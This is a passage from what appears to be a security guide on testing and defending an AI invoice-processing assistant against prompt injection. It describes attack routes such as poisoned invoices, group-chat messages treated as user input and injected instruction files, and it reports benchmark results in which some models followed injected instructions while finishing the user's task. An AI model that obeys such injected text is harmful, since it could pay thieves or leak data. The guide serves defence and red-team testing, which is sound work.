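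The approver still can't tell from this information who owns the new account, and has to ask Harlow Paper through a channel that the sender of the invoice doesn't control. The approver, who should not be the clerk who started the task, phones the supplier on a number from the verified list, because an attacker could have supplied any number in the invoice, the email or the ledger.

The approver asks the supplier to read out its new account number and types it into the request. The harness compares it with the number in the stored tool call and enables the approve button only if they match. If the approver read the number aloud instead, a busy employee at the supplier might agree without checking. Typing the number also makes it much harder to approve the change out of habit. Habitual approval is the usual weakness of human review and one of AI Now's reasons for distrusting it.

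The approval should cover this supplier and this account number, work once, and expire at the end of the day. After approval, the harness itself saves the number it stored and updates the verified list, without asking the model to repeat the tool call. It records the phone call in a log that the assistant can't write to, so a false ledger note about an earlier call doesn't count as confirmation. If the approver refuses, the assistant can't submit the change again until a clerk starts a new task.

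The same procedure has to apply when a clerk types the new number into the chat, because the clerk may have copied it from the invoice. The operator should therefore tighten the earlier rule that accepted any number a clerk entered.

A genuine change of account will now require a phone call and may be delayed by a day. If nobody at Harlow Paper answers, the old account stays on the list and the harness holds the payment until someone does.

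## Test the arrangement against an attacker who adapts

The accounts assistant now has a confined parser, a reader that returns only fields, labels on its data, and a phone call before any change of bank details. Any of these controls can fail, just as Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction its operator had configured. The operator has to look for such failures by attacking a copy of the whole system that uses invented suppliers and a payment service that moves no money.

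### State the forbidden outcomes

The test needs a list of outcomes that the company wants to prevent, written so that software can check for them:

- The payment service receives an order for an account that is not on the verified list.
- The verified list contains a new account that nobody confirmed by phone.
- One supplier's data reaches anyone else outside the company.
- The company pays an invoice twice, or pays more than the purchase order allows.

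The operator should use the logs of the payment service, the ledger and the mail server to determine whether an attack succeeded. To detect leaks, the operator can plant canaries, which are unique strings with no legitimate use, and search for them in everything the system sends out. *CodeIPI* (2026), a ready-made test of coding agents by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), plants canaries in a file and in environment variables. It runs the agent in a container with no outside network connection.

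Many researchers have a language model read the agent's log and judge whether the attack worked, which is less reliable. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their model judge with human reviewers on a sample of runs. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the reviewers found that the agent had followed the injection.

Some attacks never produce a forbidden action. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a provider put instructions in its own product description, which a personal assistant read while helping a user choose. The assistant needed no extra permissions, and the user made the final choice. In one of three test environments, the instructions raised the share of users who chose that product by an average of 77.4 percentage points. The users were language models, so the figure doesn't predict how people would behave. But if the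 accounts assistant ever recommends suppliers, its operator should compare the clerks' choices with and without injected text.

### Place attacks in every source

The test needs at least one attack for each of the twelve pairs of source and action in the operator's inventory. Some attacks should contain instructions, and others should contain only a false fact, such as a thief's account number on an otherwise normal invoice. An attack through the ledger needs two sessions, one to write a false note and another to read it.

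Test attacks should reach the agent the same way real content does. *GitInject* (2026), a study of coding agents in build pipelines, argues that simulated tests miss factors that decide whether an attack works in a real pipeline. In one attack it identifies, an outsider adds an instruction file to a proposed change, and the agent loads the file as the operator's own instructions before reading the rest of the change. A test that inserts hostile text only into tool results would miss this attack. For the accounts assistant, the tester should send real emails to a test mailbox and let the parser open real PDFs.

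### Switch each control on and off

If every attack fails with all the controls on, the operator still doesn't know which control stopped them. The model may have ignored the injected text, in which case a change to a cheaper model could expose a rule that never worked. The operator should therefore repeat the attacks on the test copy with individual controls switched off:

| Control | How to switch it off in the test | Outcome to look for |
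|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | Give the full invoice text to the model that can act | An email or record change that the clerk didn't request |
| Labels | Mark every value as trusted | The invoice's account number saved in the ledger |
| Payment rule | Accept any valid account number | A payment to an unlisted account |
| Approval | Approve every request automatically | A new bank account that nobody confirmed |

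Removing one control may make no difference because another stops the same attack. This overlap is useful protection, but it can hide a broken control. Four controls have only 16 combinations of on and off, so the operator can test them all.

The gate also needs a test that doesn't depend on the model. Mellafe Zuvic replaced the model with a fixed output that requested the harmful call, and the operator can do the same for each forbidden outcome. The gate should refuse the call every time.

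### Measure completed work in the same runs

An agent that does nothing resists every attack, so each run needs to record both whether the attacker reached the goal and whether the agent finished the clerk's task correctly. In a test described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), PromptGuard discarded any document it flagged, along with the data the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent it protected completed only 16.19 percent of the users' tasks.

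Nguyen and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 3.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest of the 19 models they tested. They warn that this isn't evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut the runs short. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs but also followed the injection in 26.3 percent, often because it treated the injected instructions as a necessary step in the work. When it did both, a clerk who saw the finished task would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

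The operator should also run a few months of ordinary invoices with no attacks through the assistant and count how many it completes, refers to staff or wrongly refuses.

### Test the parser separately

Tests of injected text provide no information about malformed files. A success rate is also less useful for such files, because an exploit for a particular flaw may work nearly every time on one version of a library and never on the next.

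The usual way to find such flaws is fuzzing, in which a program makes thousands of damaged variants of valid files and records which ones make the parser crash or hang. The operator should do this on a disposable machine with no credentials or network connection, using the parser version the assistant runs. After each failure, the harness should stop the process, refer the invoice to a clerk and open the next one normally. A crash is a reason to update or replace the library and to report the flaw to its maintainers.

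Fuzzing can't prove that no flaws remain, so the operator also needs the earlier confinement test, which replaces the parser with a harmless program.

### From AgentDojo to live systems

The usual shared test for comparing models and defences has been AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives the agent a separate set of tools for each simulated application and records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the injected task.

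AgentDojo made defences such as Progent, FIDES and CaMeL much easier to compare, but its standard attacks have become a weak test of current models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning their scores are too close to perfect to show further improvement.

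Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested a working installation of OpenClaw on a virtual machine instead. It had test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker had five possible goals:

- send out wallet information
- send out a summary of the inbox
- switch off the firewall
- run a script from outside
- transfer cryptocurrency

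The researchers built 169 cases from these goals and 12 ways of presenting an attack, such as adding the harmful instruction to the end of an ordinary checklist. They counted an attack as successful only if the injected content influenced the agent and the attack achieved its goal. A model judged the logs, and the researchers also checked for effects such as sent emails and changed settings.

They ran the cases on five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.5. The results depended heavily on where the attack was placed:

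| Source of the attack | Cases per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public posts on GitHub's Gist service | 50 | 0% | 20% |

The group-chat result comes mainly from a fault in the harness. OpenClaw gave messages from group members the same role in the model's input as the user's own messages, although it marked tool results as tool results. A stranger who couldn't message the agent directly could therefore still give it instructions through a group. A better model might not help, because the harness had labeled the stranger's words as the user's.

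The overall success rates, from 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are a poor guide to any particular agent. Email, documents and Gist posts make up 150 of the 169 cases, so they largely determine the overall rates. An agent that reads mostly group chats would do far worse. The email row is the most relevant to the accounts assistant, though the samples are small and the models are no longer the newest.

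Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that combined a filter for suspicious text with rules on tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell to zero, and the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But the researchers had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources in this test, and they don't claim general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped if the harness referred it to a person. People often approved harmful requests in the studies of approval, so some of those attacks might well have succeeded.

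*INFUSE* covers longer work by coding agents, with 40 tasks and 56 attacks. The agent can run any shell command inside a container, and the attacks appear in file names, file contents, configuration files, program output and archives. In 26,220 runs without added defences, attacks succeeded on average across the models 19.6 percent of the time according to the model judge, and 15.4 percent according to automatic checks for concrete effects. Success rates by task ranged from 4.6 percent for an image-processing job to 51.6 percent for technical writing. The researchers examined five tasks with high success rates, all of which required the agent to explore its surroundings before acting. They didn't compare these with safer tasks, so the exploration may not be the cause.

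Whether an attack worked also depended on the harness. When the researchers repeated successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex with the same model and task, only 102 of 456 worked again. An operator therefore can't assume that a benchmark's attack success rate will hold in another harness, even with the same model.

The researchers also adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to their shell-based agent, and neither measurably reduced the attack success rate. Both systems did far better on AgentDojo. One likely reason is that rules for shell commands are hard to write. The researchers apply the finding only to their own adaptations, which did not include CaMeL's full design.

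### How models learn to disregard instructions in data

Developers also train models to resist injection. They give the model a user's task and a tool result with an instruction hidden in it, then reward it for finishing the task and ignoring the instruction. Over many examples, the model becomes less likely to follow commands that appear in data. But it still receives instructions and data through the same channel, so training can't guarantee that it will ignore every hidden instruction.

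Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models with extra training of this kind. The attack success rate was 11.5 percent for the smaller model, down from 25.8 percent for the ordinary version, and 7.8 percent for the larger one, down from 29.6 percent. The improvement was clear, but about one attack in thirteen still succeeded against the larger model.

The training depends on a good supply of attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to search for successful injections. The training used self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to find weaknesses and make later models more robust.

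Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two automated attack tools on the same small model, according to Help Net Security. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 times and the other copy 11 times.

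That is a small difference in a small test, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the models learned little from the extra examples. An operator told that a vendor tested thousands of attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

### What developers report

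*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes safety results from Claude Opus 5's system card, the report that accompanied the model. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attack succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent. The 15-attempt success rate was 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

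According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026, that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13 percent robust to indirect injection. The remaining 2.87 percent can't be compared with Anthropic's figures because the two companies use different tests. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent against direct attacks on its order of priority among instructions.

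Gray Swan now also publishes results itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and slightly more often against Anthropic's models. They succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own model to keep its invoices private may therefore be choosing a model that is much easier to mislead.

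How well a model resists attacks can depend heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 percent.

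Safeguards protected browser agents much more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder notes that this result depends on auto mode being on. An operator has to check the setting, the number of attempts and which safeguards were running before using any of these numbers.

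### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

A fixed set of attacks is written before the defence it tests, or at least without knowledge of it. A real attacker can study the defence first, which is the problem the title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) refers to. A defence that stops known attacks has not yet been tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers found signs that adaptive attacks succeed more often against their own defence, PIPETTE, which trains a model on more varied attacks and teaches it to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 tasks that were harder to defend than AgentDojo as a whole. Revision therefore doesn't explain the entire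 difference, but the result from standard attacks would have been misleading on its own.

People can adapt as well. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 public competition in which participants found more than 8,000 successful attacks, including some against each of the 13 models tested. Some of those models had deployed defences.

The operator's testers should therefore know the rules, see why each attempt failed and have time to try again. They should vary the technique as well as the wording. Anthropic tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. For the accounts assistant, it would be sensible to start with such a tool and then have a person who understands how invoices get paid try to attack it. The operator should keep some attacks secret from whoever repairs the system and use them to check the repairs.

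### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether injections could get past auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic reports that no attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

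GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, failed in 5.83 percent of attempts with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03 percent without it. The test used a July version of Codex, and OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published.

The test provides much less evidence about auto mode itself, because most of the protection came from the models. With permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models failed in only 0.09 percent of attempts, or about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, a second set of 2,160 would still contain no successful attacks about one time in seven.

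The attacks also weren't strictly adaptive, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, so it could not prepare for these particular attacks, but an attacker who could revise them against Opus 5 and auto mode might have done better.

### How much zero successes prove

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

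p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 720 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 0.42 percent. If the true rate were higher, 720 straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so an operator who wants a bound of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because a model that ignores a particular email once will probably ignore it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4.1 percent. The right bound probably lies between the two.

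Older results illustrate this dependence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38 and 99 percent. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed repeatedly in others.

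Neither bound covers new kinds of attack, because the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the researcher Johann Rehberger found a different kind of attack in August 2026, which Rehberger says got past auto mode 80 percent of the time. Willison had warned in June that even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The formula would give a bound of 0.05 percent for those attempts, but that bound would apply only to similar attackers.

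A low rate can also add up. Suppose 0.4 percent of hostile documents succeed, slightly less than the more favourable bound for the Trajectory Labs test. The chance that at least one of 500 independent documents succeeds is:

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

This applies only to hostile documents. An agent that reads random web pages might take years to encounter 500 serious attacks, given how rarely researchers found them. But a thief targeting this company can send 500 different invoices within weeks. Sending the same invoice 500 times would help the thief less, because those attempts wouldn't be independent.

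The operator should therefore plan for the reader to be misled eventually and use the test to find out what happens next. If the worst result is an overpayment of less than 2,000 pounds to a supplier the company knows, the finance manager may accept it. If even one attack leads to a payment to an unlisted account, the operator has to close that route before using the assistant. The operator should repeat the tests whenever the model, the harness, the parser or a permission rule changes.
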